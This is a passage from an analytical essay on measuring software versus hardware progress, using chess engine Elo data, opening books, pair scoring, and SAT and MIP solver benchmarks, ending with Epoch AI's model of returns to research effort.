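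Extra processors have a similar effect to extra time. In replies to Jouni (2025), *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, a forum user quoted two tests in which a new development version gained 44.8 points with one processor core and 40.5 with eight. Each figure had a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the drop is probably real, but small.

A researcher can report different software gains for the same two programs by changing only the thinking time. Any reported gain needs to come with the time limit, the hardware and the starting positions.

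### Compression or diminishing returns?

The gain from doubling an engine's thinking time also falls as time controls get longer. rebel13.nl's *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* treats this as a well-known effect. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion of the engine Komodo, Kai Laskos extrapolated that another doubling would bring no gain once Komodo reached 3,700 to 3,800 on CCRL's rating scale, because it would then draw every game against itself.

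The falling gains have two possible explanations. Each doubling may improve play as much as before, with draws hiding the improvement. Or extra searching may achieve less, because an engine close to perfect play has few mistakes left and those are harder to remove.

A simple model shows why we cannot decide between them from the Elo gains alone. Suppose a player loses only by making a losing mistake when the opponent makes none, and each doubling halves the chance of making such a mistake in a game.

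| Chance of a losing mistake, before and after doubling | Draws | Wins per loss | Elo gap | Gap from decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32% to 16%** | 62% | 2.5 | 56 | 157 |
| **16% to 8%** | 79% | 2.2 | 28 | 136 |
| **8% to 4%** | 89% | 2.1 | 14 | 128 |
| **4% to 2%** | 94% | 2.0 | 7 | 124 |

The Elo gain halves with each doubling, even though each one removes half of the remaining mistakes. If the last doubling had instead reduced the mistakes only from 4% to 3.6%, the engine would have won 1.1 games per loss and gained about 1 Elo point. The number of wins per loss therefore helps to separate the two explanations, because it stays well above 1 if extra searching still removes a large share of the mistakes and approaches 1 if it does not.

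Kominek's match favours the compression explanation for Stockfish 11, because doubling the search still produced 3.1 wins per loss even at hundreds of millions of nodes per move. Blass (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, asked about ratings based only on wins and losses. Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, replied that gains on such a scale do not shrink with more time and may even grow. This fits the same explanation, but it is an expert's recollection and not a published measurement.

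Stronger evidence comes from changing the starting positions while keeping the engines the same. Kominek calculated the rating gap between the ten highest-rated engines and a group of 12 rated about 160 points lower, separately for each of the 324 positions. The gap ranged from 84 points, in a position where 81% of games were drawn, to 245 points, in one where 52% were drawn. The standard chess position gave the third-smallest gap. Luck may have widened the range somewhat, since Kominek picked the extremes from many positions, but the engines' strength didn't change, so much of the difference must come from the Elo scale.

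Compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The newer Stockfish versions could draw some games no matter how much their opponent searched, so extra computation could not gain the opponent any more points in those games. This is a real limit for a player who cares only about results, but it does not mean the program has stopped improving.

The most useful experiment would double the search repeatedly for several engines and record wins, draws and losses at each step, using the same starting positions. Matches between different engines at each step would guard against the self-play error. Near perfect play, the experiment would require many games. If 98% of games are draws, a tester needs 10,000 games to get 200 decisive ones.

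Testers can also measure progress without a rating scale. Stockfish's developers say version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. A speedup ratio like this does not shrink just because good players often draw.

### Draw rates in 2025 and 2026

The leading engine tournament, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), ends each season with a superfinal, now 100 games long. Recent superfinals have had far fewer draws than those of a few years ago. The results below come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, and the Elo gaps are calculated from them using the Elo formula.

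| Superfinal | Stockfish's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Season 14 (2018–19)** | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| **Season 27 (2024–25)** | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
| **Season 28 (2025)** | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| **Season 29 (2026)** | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

The organisers choose openings that give one side an advantage, so the decisive results don't mean that the engines have become worse at holding draws. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), the engines had almost no freedom to choose the opening variation. In *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*, a forum user replayed the season 29 openings with a group of engines. After 1,196 games, White had won 50.4%, Black 1.6%, and 48% were draws.

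The season 27 result also shows that two matches with the same Elo gap can have very different ratios of wins to losses. Stockfish scored 58.5 points out of 100, the same score as in its developers' example of 19 wins, 79 draws and 2 losses. That score gives a gap of 60 Elo points, but the winner had 1.9 wins per loss in the superfinal and 9.5 in the example.

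## Do unbalanced openings and other scoring methods repair the scale?

An unbalanced opening favours one side, usually White, so testers play it as a pair of games with colours reversed. Equal engines score an average of one point each per pair. A stronger engine is more likely to win with the favoured side and to draw with the other.

In this invented example, engine A is slightly stronger than engine B. With unbalanced openings, A wins 70% of its games as White and draws the rest. As Black, it draws 60% and loses 40%.

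| Openings | A wins | Draws | A loses | A's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 4% | 95% | 1% | 51.5% | 10 |
| **Unbalanced** | 35% | 45% | 20% | 57.5% | 53 |

With unbalanced openings, the gap between the same two engines is five times as large. But the number of wins per loss falls from 4 to 1.75, because both engines now win games as White. That ratio leaves out draws, which helps a tester when the openings are balanced, but it is much less informative when they are unbalanced.

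### What happens to a real match

*Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes how Stefan Pohl, who tests engines as a hobby, built unbalanced openings from human games. He took games between players rated at least 2200, cut them off after six or eight moves and had the engine KomodoDragon evaluate each final position. The published sets give White an advantage of 0.85 to 1.29 pawns. Pohl then had Stockfish 16 play the engine Torch 1 from different sets, with three minutes per engine plus a second per move. These are five of the 1,000-game matches.

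| Openings | Draws | Wins per loss | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced (8moves_v3)** | 92% | 3.2 | 15 |
| **Balanced (Feobos)** | 91% | 7.1 | 24 |
| **White ahead by 0.85 to 0.94** | 57% | 3.5 | 85 |
| **White ahead by 0.95 to 1.04** | 46% | 2.3 | 77 |
| **White ahead by 1.05 to 1.14** | 36% | 1.9 | 73 |

Across all the unbalanced sets, the gap ranged from 67 to 92 points. Pohl recommends openings that produce 45% to 60% draws. With more lopsided openings, each engine too often wins its game as White, and the pair ends 1–1. In the table, the gap falls slightly with such openings, though the fall is within the range of chance.

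Unbalanced openings raise the limit on the Elo gap between two engines but do not remove it. In *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (Picado, 2022), a forum discussion, Larry Kaufman pointed out that if neither engine ever loses with the good side, the stronger one can at best win one game of each pair and draw the other. That is a 75% score, or a gap of about 191 Elo. Kaufman saw no obvious limit for a whole rating list as long as testers pair engines of similar strength, and thought ratings might reach 5,000 or 6,000.

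Unbalanced openings can even shrink the Elo gap between very unequal engines. Dann Corbit gave an example in *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?* (Matovic, 2024). An engine that would win four of ten games and draw six might, with two nearly lost openings in the match, win five, draw three and lose two, which cuts its lead from 147 Elo points to 108. Stockfish's developers found a mild case of this in very fast games, with 5 seconds per engine plus 0.05 seconds per move. The gap between versions 7 and 15 was 628 points on their unbalanced set and 661 on noob_3moves, a balanced one. On 8moves_v3, another ordinary set, the gap was 555 points, more than 100 below the noob_3moves result.

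Even openings described as "balanced" vary widely. A participant in the 2022 discussion compared two records of Stockfish 15 against KomodoDragon 3. On one rating list the engines had drawn all 68 of their games, while on another Stockfish had won 13 and drawn 137, a lead of 30 rating points. Kaufman checked the second list's openings and found a few that left White nearly a pawn ahead. The matches also differed in thinking time, so the openings may not explain the whole difference between the results.

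Some testers reject unbalanced openings. In Pohl's *UHO 2024 released*, Graham Banks of the testing group CCRL prefers balanced ones because he loves chess as the best human players play it. In the 2024 discussion, Peter Berger proposed avoiding draws another way, by keeping natural openings and testing the top engines against weaker opponents. Choosing openings is like choosing a benchmark set, since a gain measured from positions that strong players avoid may not carry over to the positions they reach.

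### Why gains from different sets do not add up

Suppose B in the invented example had improved on an older engine, C, by exactly as much as A improved on B. If a tester measured the older step with balanced openings and got 10 points, then measured the newer step with unbalanced openings and got 53, progress would appear to have become five times faster even though its pace had not changed. The total of 63 would also be wrong on both scales, since two equal steps come to about 20 points with balanced openings and 105 with unbalanced ones.

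In 2023, Stockfish's developers switched from balanced to unbalanced openings for measuring progress. They have since measured the gap between versions 14 and 17 on both kinds of opening.

| Time per engine | Openings | Ordinary Elo gap | Gap by Stockfish's pair formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 s + 0.1 s per move** | Unbalanced | 165 | 185 |
| **10 s + 0.1 s per move** | Balanced | 108 | 155 |
| **60 s + 0.6 s per move** | Unbalanced | 164 | 221 |
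| **60 s + 0.6 s per move** | Balanced | 72 | 205 |

In the longer games, the choice of openings more than doubles the ordinary gap. It changes the figure in the last column by only 8%. That column uses a formula based on game pairs:

gap = 100 × log10((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1.5–0.5) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost 0.5–1.5))

The measure excludes tied pairs, so the gap doesn't shrink when both games in a pair are draws or White wins both. Stockfish's developers call the measure nearly independent of the opening set, but in the shorter games the two figures still differ by about a fifth.

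The three results in the table also differ on whether the newer version's lead grows with thinking time. In ordinary Elo, the lead shrinks with balanced openings and stays level with unbalanced ones, but under the pair formula it grows. Giving the older version extra time until the match is even resolves the disagreement, because a gap of zero is the same on every scale. Version 14 needed about six times as much time in the ten-second games and about 16 times as much in the one-minute games. The 16-fold figure is an extrapolation, since the longest handicap in the published data is eightfold, but version 17 was still ahead at that handicap. The pair formula therefore shows the correct direction.

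Like any measure that leaves out draws, it can depend heavily on a few results. In the one-minute games from balanced openings, version 14 won only 131 of 35,840 pairs, and the 205 points depend heavily on those wins.

### The dispute over Stockfish's opening book

A tester's file of openings is called a book. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess objected to the book Stockfish's developers use. PavelChess had a recent Stockfish play a copy of itself from the book's first 500 positions, with one copy limited to 200,000 nodes and the other to 100,000. The copy with more nodes won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122.

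PavelChess concluded that about 25% of the positions were so lopsided that even doubling the search could not produce a 1.5–0.5 result, and proposed removing them. The figure is the 122 losses divided by the 500 positions, assuming that no position produced two losses. A good change to the program usually gains only 0.5 to 2 Elo points, far less than doubling the search, so it is even less likely to avoid those losses.

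One reply on behalf of the project said the developers were already tracking how sharp the book's positions were and might filter some out later, but saw no urgent need. Another reply invited PavelChess to build a better book and test it using the project's published procedure for comparing books.

The match does not show that a quarter of the book is useless. One loss does not prove that a position is hopeless, because the engine might hold it next time. In the developers' one-minute games between versions 14 and 17, which used the same book, only 15% of pairs were tied. Evidently, many positions that led to tied pairs when the search was doubled can still separate engines that are further apart in strength.

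The two copies were also easy to tell apart with this book, which gave a gap of 105 Elo points. If all 122 positions had produced 1–1 ties and the developers had removed them, the same results would give a gap of about 143 points. But part of that rise would be luck, for the same reason that choosing instances because of one slow run makes a new solver look better. Only a new match on the remaining positions would give a fair figure.

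Hopeless positions mainly waste computing time. A pair of games that always ends 1–1 doesn't help tell the engines apart, so a book in which a quarter of the positions behave this way needs a third more games than one without them. These positions also make the gap between the engines look smaller, which matters when comparing gaps across books, but they cannot put the engines in the wrong order.

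### Scoring games in pairs

An engine can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points in a pair of games. Fishtest, the system that tests changes to Stockfish, analyses these five outcomes instead of separate wins, draws and losses. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this saves a substantial amount of testing.

*Stockfish* (2025), a forum log of updates, records a small code change from May 2025 that gained 1.18 Elo points over 177,720 games against the old version.

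| Points for the new version | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of pairs** | 91 | 19,130 | 49,813 | 19,736 | 90 |

The gain is 3.0 times its standard error (the typical size of the random error) if a tester calculates that error from the pairs of games, but only 2.0 times if the tester treats the games as independent. The tester would then need about 2.3 times as many games to reach the same certainty.

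Pairs help because an opening that lets an engine win as White usually hurts its chances as Black. The two results partly cancel, so the total for the pair varies less than the total of two unrelated games. Michel (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, confirmed that the two games are correlated but did not fully explain why. One possible reason is that Fishtest mostly compares near-identical programs, which might play similar games from the same position whether or not it is balanced.

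So far the pairs have changed only the margin of error. Some testers also count each pair as a single win, draw or loss, which produces a new scale. Next Chess Move (2025), a site that tests Stockfish's development versions, reports figures on both the per-game and per-pair scales for 20,000 games against Stockfish 15. The Stockfish developers' pair formula gives a third figure for the same results.

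| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary Elo** | 106 |
| **Stockfish's pair formula** | 129 |
| **Each pair as one win, draw or loss** | 232 |

Scoring games in pairs counts a 1.5–0.5 result as a full win, which removes the ceiling of 191 points. Kominek recommends it for this reason. In Pohl (2026), *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, Stockfish 17.1 leads the engine Stormphrax by 187 points when the 120,000 games are scored singly and by 451 when the same games are scored in pairs. The margin of error rises only from 4 points to 5.5, so the engines are easier to rank. But reading the 451 points as an ordinary Elo gap would overstate Stockfish's expected score against Stormphrax as 93%, when the single-game ratings imply 75%.

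### Normalised Elo

Normalised Elo divides an engine's average advantage by the spread of its results. For a share of wins w, a share of draws d and a score s = w + d/2, the formula for single games is:

n = (s − 1/2) / √(w + d/4 − s²)

The square root is the standard deviation of one game's score. For pairs, with m as the average number of points per pair and σ as its standard deviation, the equivalent is:

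n = (m − 1) / (√2 × σ)

The √2 converts the result back to single games. Michel (2019), in *Opening testing suites efficiency*, called the factors of 2 in the pair version "confusing".

The number of games needed for a gap of two standard errors is (2/n)². Here are the results for engines A and B.

| Openings and scoring | Elo gap | Normalised Elo | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 10 | 0.14 | 218 |
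| **Unbalanced, single games** | 53 | 0.21 | 94 |
| **Unbalanced, pairs** | 53 | 0.32 | 40 |

Unbalanced openings increase the average advantage, but they also make individual results vary more, so a fivefold increase in the Elo gap raises normalised Elo by only about half. Scoring games in pairs removes much of this extra variation.

An opening book that produces a smaller Elo gap can still be the more efficient one. In *Opening testing suites efficiency*, Laskos gave one copy of Stockfish twice as much time as another and ran 2,000 games with each of two books. The first book gave an Elo gap of 122 and a normalised figure of 0.557, and the second gave 119 and 0.584. The second book had the smaller gap but the higher normalised figure, although both differences are small enough to be chance. Laskos predicted that once balanced openings produced 85% draws, switching to unbalanced openings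 and scoring in pairs would cut the number of games needed to about a quarter. Above 90%, the saving would approach a factor of ten. Checkers testers had made the same switch more than a decade earlier.

Fishtest sets its pass marks in normalised Elo, scaled to resemble ordinary Elo points. It plays games until the results are about 19 times as likely under one assumed gain as under another. For the change from May 2025, the two assumed gains were 0.5 and 2.5. The expected length of a test then depends only on these two gains, not on the opening book or the draw rate. This suits developers who have to decide whether to keep a change and have many more to test.

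Normalised Elo is badly suited to measuring decades of progress because its gaps do not add up. Suppose no games end in draws, A beats B three times out of four, and B does the same to C. The Elo formula then predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten, a gap of 382 points, which is the sum of the two 191-point steps. In normalised Elo, each step is 0.58 but the whole gap is 1.33, more than the sum of 1.15. Over larger gaps the mismatch becomes severe, because the spread of game results shrinks towards zero as one engine wins everything. Laskos, in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, examined a set of engines spread over about 1,500 Elo points.

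### Rating lists and the inflation argument

The level of a rating list is a matter of choice, because adding 200 points to every engine on it changes no prediction. This weakens rating lists as a source for long-run comparisons, even though some have run for decades. It also means that CCRL can rate the same Stockfish 200 points higher on its blitz list than on its list for slower games. CCRL (2026) calculates its blitz ratings from 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs, and none of those games connects the blitz list to the slower one.

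Testers could connect the pools by having engines with blitz time play engines with more time. Stockfish with more time would presumably beat Stockfish with blitz time, and the combined list would rank it higher, the reverse of what the separate lists suggest. In De Billoëz's discussion, Kominek said that CCRL's testers had shown no interest in this. The Swedish association SSDF, whose list Kominek describes as defunct, did something similar. Whenever it bought new computers, it played games between the old machines and the new ones to keep the list continuous.

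SSDF also tried to keep its ratings in line with those of human players and repeatedly lowered the whole list. Kominek quotes these adjustments from the Chess Programming Wiki.

| Year | Points removed |
|---|---|
| **1985** | 49, then another 23 |
| **1986** | 17 to 22 |
| **1987** | about 3 |
| **1988** | about 18 |
| **1989** | about 70 |
| **2000** | 100 |

The adjustments total about 280 points. They do not affect gaps within one edition of the list, but they distort comparisons between editions. For example, an engine rated 2,600 just after the 100-point cut in 2000 was 100 points stronger than one rated 2,600 just before it. Anyone who plots progress from old printed lists has to add the removed points back.

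Pohl cited the Swedish list as proof that computer ratings always inflate, at slow time limits as well as fast ones. Kominek objected to the word "inflate" and prefers to say that scales compress or stretch. Chess federations update human ratings game by game, and new players bring in points of uncertain value, so the general level can drift. Engine testers recalculate all ratings together from the full set of games, so their ratings can't inflate in this way.

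Kominek is right about the mechanism, but a stretched scale can still explain Pohl's observation. For example, two engines might be 200 points apart when they play people and 300 points apart when they play each other. If the testers set the weaker one at its correct human rating of 2,000, the stronger one appears at 2,300 instead of 2,200. Lowering the list by 100 points corrects the stronger engine but leaves the weaker one at 1,900. No single adjustment can correct both, so testers will have to keep lowering the list as stronger engines join it.

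Current rating lists still show very different gains for the same progress. Computer Chess Index (2026) has separate ratings for three time limits. From Stockfish 10 in 2018 to Stockfish 18 in January 2026, the gain is 424 points at the shortest limit, 305 at the middle one and 272 at the longest.

Adding up the gains that developers announce with each release works no better. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over its predecessor and won up to 12 times as many game pairs as it lost. For Stockfish 17 the figures were 46 points and 4.5 times, so the two releases had similar Elo gains but very different pair ratios. The announced gains of versions 17, 18 and 19 add up to 136 points. In *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) had each older version play 3,000 games against Stockfish 19 from unbalanced openings, with 30 minutes per engine plus five seconds per move. Version 16 finished 94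 points behind. The announcements give the largest gain found ("up to"), and each compares a release only with the one before. Pohl's figure is a better measure of the total gain from version 16 to 19 because it comes from a direct match, but only for that opening book and time limit.

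## How do these errors reach the hardware and software shares?

To calculate software's share of progress, a researcher has to combine a software gain with a hardware gain, so an error in either gain changes the share. Combining them can also add errors, because the two gains may overlap, come from different kinds of problem or use different units.

### Four counts from the SAT experiment

Fichte and colleagues needed instances small enough for a 1999 computer but not trivial for a 2019 solver. They tried several collections with the solver Glucose on modern machines. It solved almost all of the 241 instances from a 1992–93 challenge in under a second each, and it solved 43,892 instances from a much larger library in 0.36 seconds on average. Some recent competition instances were too big for the old computer. They settled on 200 instances from contests in 2009 and 2012. Glucose solved 189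 of these within the 900-second limit, in 86 seconds on average.

The table gives the most instances that any single solver finished on each computer. The solvers differ between versions of the paper. These counts come from the preprint, where the old solvers are Grasp, zChaff and siege and the new ones are Glucose, CaDiCaL and MapleSat19.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Gain from hardware |
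|---|---|---|---|
| **Best old solver** | 73 (Grasp) | 93 (siege) | 20 |
| **Best new solver** | 106 (Glucose) | 195 (MapleSat19) | 89 |
| **Gain from software** | 33 | 102 | |

Replacing both the solver and the computer adds 122 solved instances. New software alone adds 33 and new hardware alone adds 20, so the other 69 require both. Software's share of the gain is 27% (33 instances) if a researcher credits software first, but 84% (102 instances) if the researcher credits hardware first, because software then also gets those 69.

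One compromise is to average the results from the two orders, which gives software 67.5 instances, or 55%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides the 69 joint instances equally between hardware and software, but the equal split is a convention, and nothing in the counts justifies it over any other split.

The size of the joint gain also depends heavily on which programs represent each period. The last row below uses two programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who implemented solver designs from several eras in a uniform style. The older design is a plain backtracking search. The newer one also learns clauses, recording the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. Both programs simplify the instance before solving it.

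| Solvers compared | New software alone | New hardware alone | Only with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best solver in each cell** | 33 | 20 | 69 |
| **Virtual best solvers** | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| **Grasp and MapleSat19** | 4 | 3 | 115 |
| **siege and Glucose** | 69 | 56 | 26 |
| **Knuth's two designs** | 27 | 41 | 32 |

MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, but on the old computer it solved only 77 instances, 29 fewer than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, though they suspected that the solver's data structures and heavy tuning for modern hardware were responsible. The main result reverses for Knuth's programs, where the backtracking search solved 45 instances on the new computer and the clause-learning program solved 31 on the old one.

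A joint gain in solved instances doesn't prove that the new solvers make better use of the new computer. Suppose new software and new hardware each make every run 20 times faster, with or without the other, so together they make it 400 times faster. The old solver on the old computer finishes 73 instances, a 20-fold speedup raises that to 95, and a 400-fold speedup raises it to 195. We then credit software with 22 instances if we count it first and 100 if we count it second. The joint gain arises because many instances need a speedup of between 20 and 400 to finish within the time limit.

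The time limit could even explain MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer. A faster computer has much the same effect as a longer time limit, and some solvers only overtake their rivals on long runs. Memory is a less likely cause, because Fichte and colleagues limited each run to 512 MB and saw little difference when they gave some solvers 1 GB. Running times on the same instances in all four cells would help settle the question, but the old solvers' timeouts would leave many of them unknown.

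### From LP hardware to MIP totals

The total speedup of 1,000 for MIP depends on the assumption that the new computer sped up old MIP programs by a factor of about 20, as it did LP and network programs.

One instance, nw04, allows a direct check. Koch and colleagues report that the old programs took 54 seconds on it with the Pentium III and two seconds with the modern PC. That is a hardware factor of 27, or between 22 and 36 if the two seconds are rounded to the nearest second. This is reassuringly close to 20, but nw04 needed only 131 nodes on the old computer. A solver that processes hundreds of thousands of nodes may use memory quite differently, and rounding differences between machines can also change its search path.

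The lowest and highest hardware factors would give total speedups ranging from 350 to 2,350. The nine direct timings do not narrow this range, because the rough 95% interval calculated earlier for their average speedup includes all of it.

The choice of computer for comparing the solvers also affects which instances count. Koch and colleagues gave the old solvers 24 hours on the modern PC, which corresponds to about 20 days on the Pentium III. With a one-day limit on the Pentium III, the old solvers would probably have failed to finish at least the 14 instances that took between two and 24 hours on the modern PC. Speedups tend to be larger on hard instances, so excluding these would probably have lowered the algorithm factor.

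The two studies account differently for improvements in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Fichte and colleagues recompiled most of their old solvers with modern compilers, so gains from better compilation count towards neither hardware nor software. Koch and colleagues had only the original commercial programs, so any gain from newer compilers counts towards algorithms, though they thought this effect was small.

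Better algorithms can also reduce the gain from newer hardware. Koch and colleagues note that modern processors gain speed mainly by adding cores, which help a MIP solver process more nodes at once, while better algorithms reduce the number of nodes. The old solvers finished two of the 339 instances without branching, and the new ones finished 25. Extra cores help much less on instances solved without branching, so a hardware factor measured with a program that searches many nodes could be too high for one that searches few.

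Each share is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total. The following table shows how such errors affect the shares by changing one figure at a time, using values from earlier sections.

| Choice | Algorithm factor | Hardware factor | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published figures** | 50 | 20 | 57% |
| **Hardware tested on a busy PC** | 50 | 9.5 | 63% |
| **Highest hardware factor on any LP** | 50 | 47 | 50% |
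| **Gain from tuning removed (pessimistic guess)** | 18 | 20 | 49% |
| **Timeouts counted as 24 hours** | 335 | 20 | 66% |
| **Timeouts counted as 240 hours (PAR-10)** | 1,647 | 20 | 71% |

The shares look stable mostly because they are calculated from logarithms. Moving from 57% to 71% means raising the total speedup from 1,000 to about 33,000. Two studies can therefore report similar shares even when their estimates of the total speedup differ enormously.

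### Converting Elo into computation

Chess testers usually measure software progress in Elo points and hardware progress as a multiple of computing speed. To compare the two, they need to know how many points extra computation is worth. They can measure this with time-odds matches, in which one copy of an engine gets twice as much time or twice as many nodes as the other. Repeating the match at many time or node limits gives a curve of rating against computation. A software gain of 200 points is then equivalent to the number of doublings in computation that would raise the engine's rating by 200 points on that curve.

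A common shortcut assumes that every doubling of speed adds the same number of Elo points. Osterlund's *Elo versus speed* cites an old rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling. When Osterlund converted a chess engine from Java to C++, its speed roughly doubled, and in initial tests it gained much more than the rule predicted.

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos measured 12 successive doublings for the engine Houdini 3. The table below shows five of them, with the last column calculated from the wins and losses alone.

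| Nodes per move | Draws | Elo gain | Gap from decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2,000 to 4,000** | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| **8,000 to 16,000** | 23% | 237 | 357 |
| **64,000 to 128,000** | 38% | 156 | 287 |
| **2 million to 4.1 million** | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| **4.1 million to 8.2 million** | 64% | 78 | 247 |

The engine gained 1,337 points between 8,000 nodes and 4.1 million, which is nine doublings, or a 512-fold increase in computation. At a fixed 70 points per doubling, that gain would correspond to 19 doublings, or about a 560,000-fold increase, which is too high by a factor of 1,100.

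This error directly distorts the hardware and software shares. Suppose computers became 512 times faster over this range, which added 1,337 points, and better software added another 500. Hardware's true share of the total gain is 73%. A researcher who credits hardware with only 70 points for each of the nine doublings gives it 630 points, or 34%, and wrongly assigns its other 707 points to software.

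At high node counts, the error can go in the opposite direction. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke found that Stockfish 8 gained only 97 points in total from the last four doublings of nodes per move, up to 17.5 million. The fixed rule would convert those 97 points to a 2.6-fold increase in computation, but the true increase was 16-fold. Hippke played as few as 100 games per step at these node counts, so the individual values are uncertain.

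The curve also differs between engines. Over three doublings, from about one to eight million nodes, Houdini 3 gained 250 points and Stockfish 8 gained 83. Laskos fitted Houdini's gain per doubling with 18,100 / (ln N)², where N is nodes per move. This formula gives 95 points at a million nodes and 42 at a billion, so 70 points per doubling is right at only one point on the curve.

Part of the decline comes from the Elo compression described earlier, as Adam Hair argued in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* In Houdini's results, the gap calculated from decisive games falls by about 40% over the series, while the ordinary Elo gap falls by about 75%. Whatever the cause of the decline, a tester doing a conversion needs a curve measured with the same engine, range of node counts and openings as the software gain.

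### Christiano's two matches

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes avoiding the conversion by adjusting the computation until an old engine and a new one play equally well. Christiano suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship and a 2021 tournament version of Stockfish, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test.

The plan uses the two matches outlined earlier, one on each computer. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old computer's computing power to beat the old engine, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's computing power to catch up.

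An invented example shows how the answers can differ so much. The new computer is 64 times as fast as the old one.

| Computation (old computer = 1) | Old engine's rating | New engine's rating |
|---|---|---|
| **1/4** | 1,900 | 2,200 |
| **1 (old computer)** | 2,200 | 2,450 |
| **64 (new computer)** | 2,650 | 2,800 |
| **4,096** | 2,800 | 2,900 |

On the old computer, the old engine is rated 2,200. The new engine reaches that rating with a quarter of the computation, so the software factor is 4. On the new computer, the new engine is rated 2,800, and the old engine needs 4,096 units of computation to match it. That is 64 times what the new computer provides, so the software factor is 64.

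Both answers are correct. An engine loses rating quickly when testers cut its computation from an already low level, so the new engine can't lose much computation on the old computer. At high levels, each doubling of computation adds little rating, so the old engine needs many doublings to catch up. An old engine may also make poor use of far more computation than its developers expected.

On a logarithmic scale, software's share in this example is 25% if its gain is a factor of 4 and 50% if its gain is a factor of 64. Christiano would count the factor of 4 as better software and the remaining factor of 16 as adaptation to bigger computers. The factor of 4 may still understate how good software for slow computers could be, because developers have largely stopped working on such software.

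The earlier comparison of Stockfish 14 and 17 fits the same pattern over a much shorter period, since the software factor rose from about 6 in ten-second games to about 16 in one-minute games.

### What hippke measured

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke had already tried something close to the first match by slowing Stockfish 8 down. Hippke estimated that the engine would reach 2,850 Elo, about world champion Garry Kasparov's level, on a 100 MHz desktop computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke put the software gain at two to three orders of magnitude in computation, or slightly more than ten years, and found that it shrank on even slower machines.

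The test kept memory constant, which probably favors the new engine, since old computers had less memory. The result also depends on which new engine is used. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on slow hardware.

For the second match, hippke could not connect versions of Fritz from before 2001 to modern testing software and used Rebel 6.0 instead, which lost every game. A longer series with much more computation for Rebel might have shown how much it needed to catch up, but hippke used two versions of Stockfish instead.

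Hippke's percentage splits need correcting. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke predicted that algorithms would account for about 70% of progress. He attributed 700 points over eight years to better versions of Stockfish and 375 points to 400 times as much computation, at 70 points per doubling. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, or 605 points at that rate, which would make algorithms' share 54%.

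The 400-fold increase was itself doubtful. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke compared a good desktop processor from 2013 with one from 2021 and found that the newer one ran Stockfish only eight times as fast. At 70 points per doubling, that speedup adds 210 points, which raises algorithms' share to 77%.

The same post covers the test mentioned earlier, in which Stockfish 3 (2013) needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13 (2021). Eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. Hippke divided that gain by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, and concluded that computation explained 30% to 50% of progress.

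That calculation has the wrong denominator, because both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware and so measure only software progress. The denominator should be total progress, which is the software gap plus the hardware gain.

| Calculation | Hardware's share |
|---|---|
| **Published: 189 / 379** | 50% |
| **Published: 189 / 631** | 30% |
| **Corrected: 189 / (189 + 379)** | 33% |
| **Corrected: 189 / (189 + 631)** | 23% |
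| **In doublings: 3 / (3 + 5)** | 38% |

The last row doesn't use Elo. The eightfold increase from hardware is three doublings and the 32-fold increase from software is five, so software contributed five of the eight doublings, or about 62%.

Hippke's split in doublings is the most reliable of the five, because the points in the other rows don't seem to share a scale. If Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from the first three doublings, each was worth 63 on average. The next two would have to close the remaining 190 points of the smaller gap, at 95 each, or the remaining 442 points of the larger one, at 221 each. But gains per doubling normally fall as computation grows. The split in doublings still applies only to fast games and these eight years, and it shows only how much computation the old version would need.

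### Epoch AI's returns to research effort

Some researchers use solver and chess data to ask how much software improves when people put more effort into it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated this for several kinds of software on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. They used a standard model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much less computation a program needs for the same result, and I is research input. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves, λ describes how strongly progress responds to more research, and θ is a constant. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If research input grows steadily by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by r times 10% a year.

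Epoch AI wanted to know whether r is above 1 because AI systems might one day do all the research on their own software. In a simple model with a fixed stock of computers, progress would then keep accelerating if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

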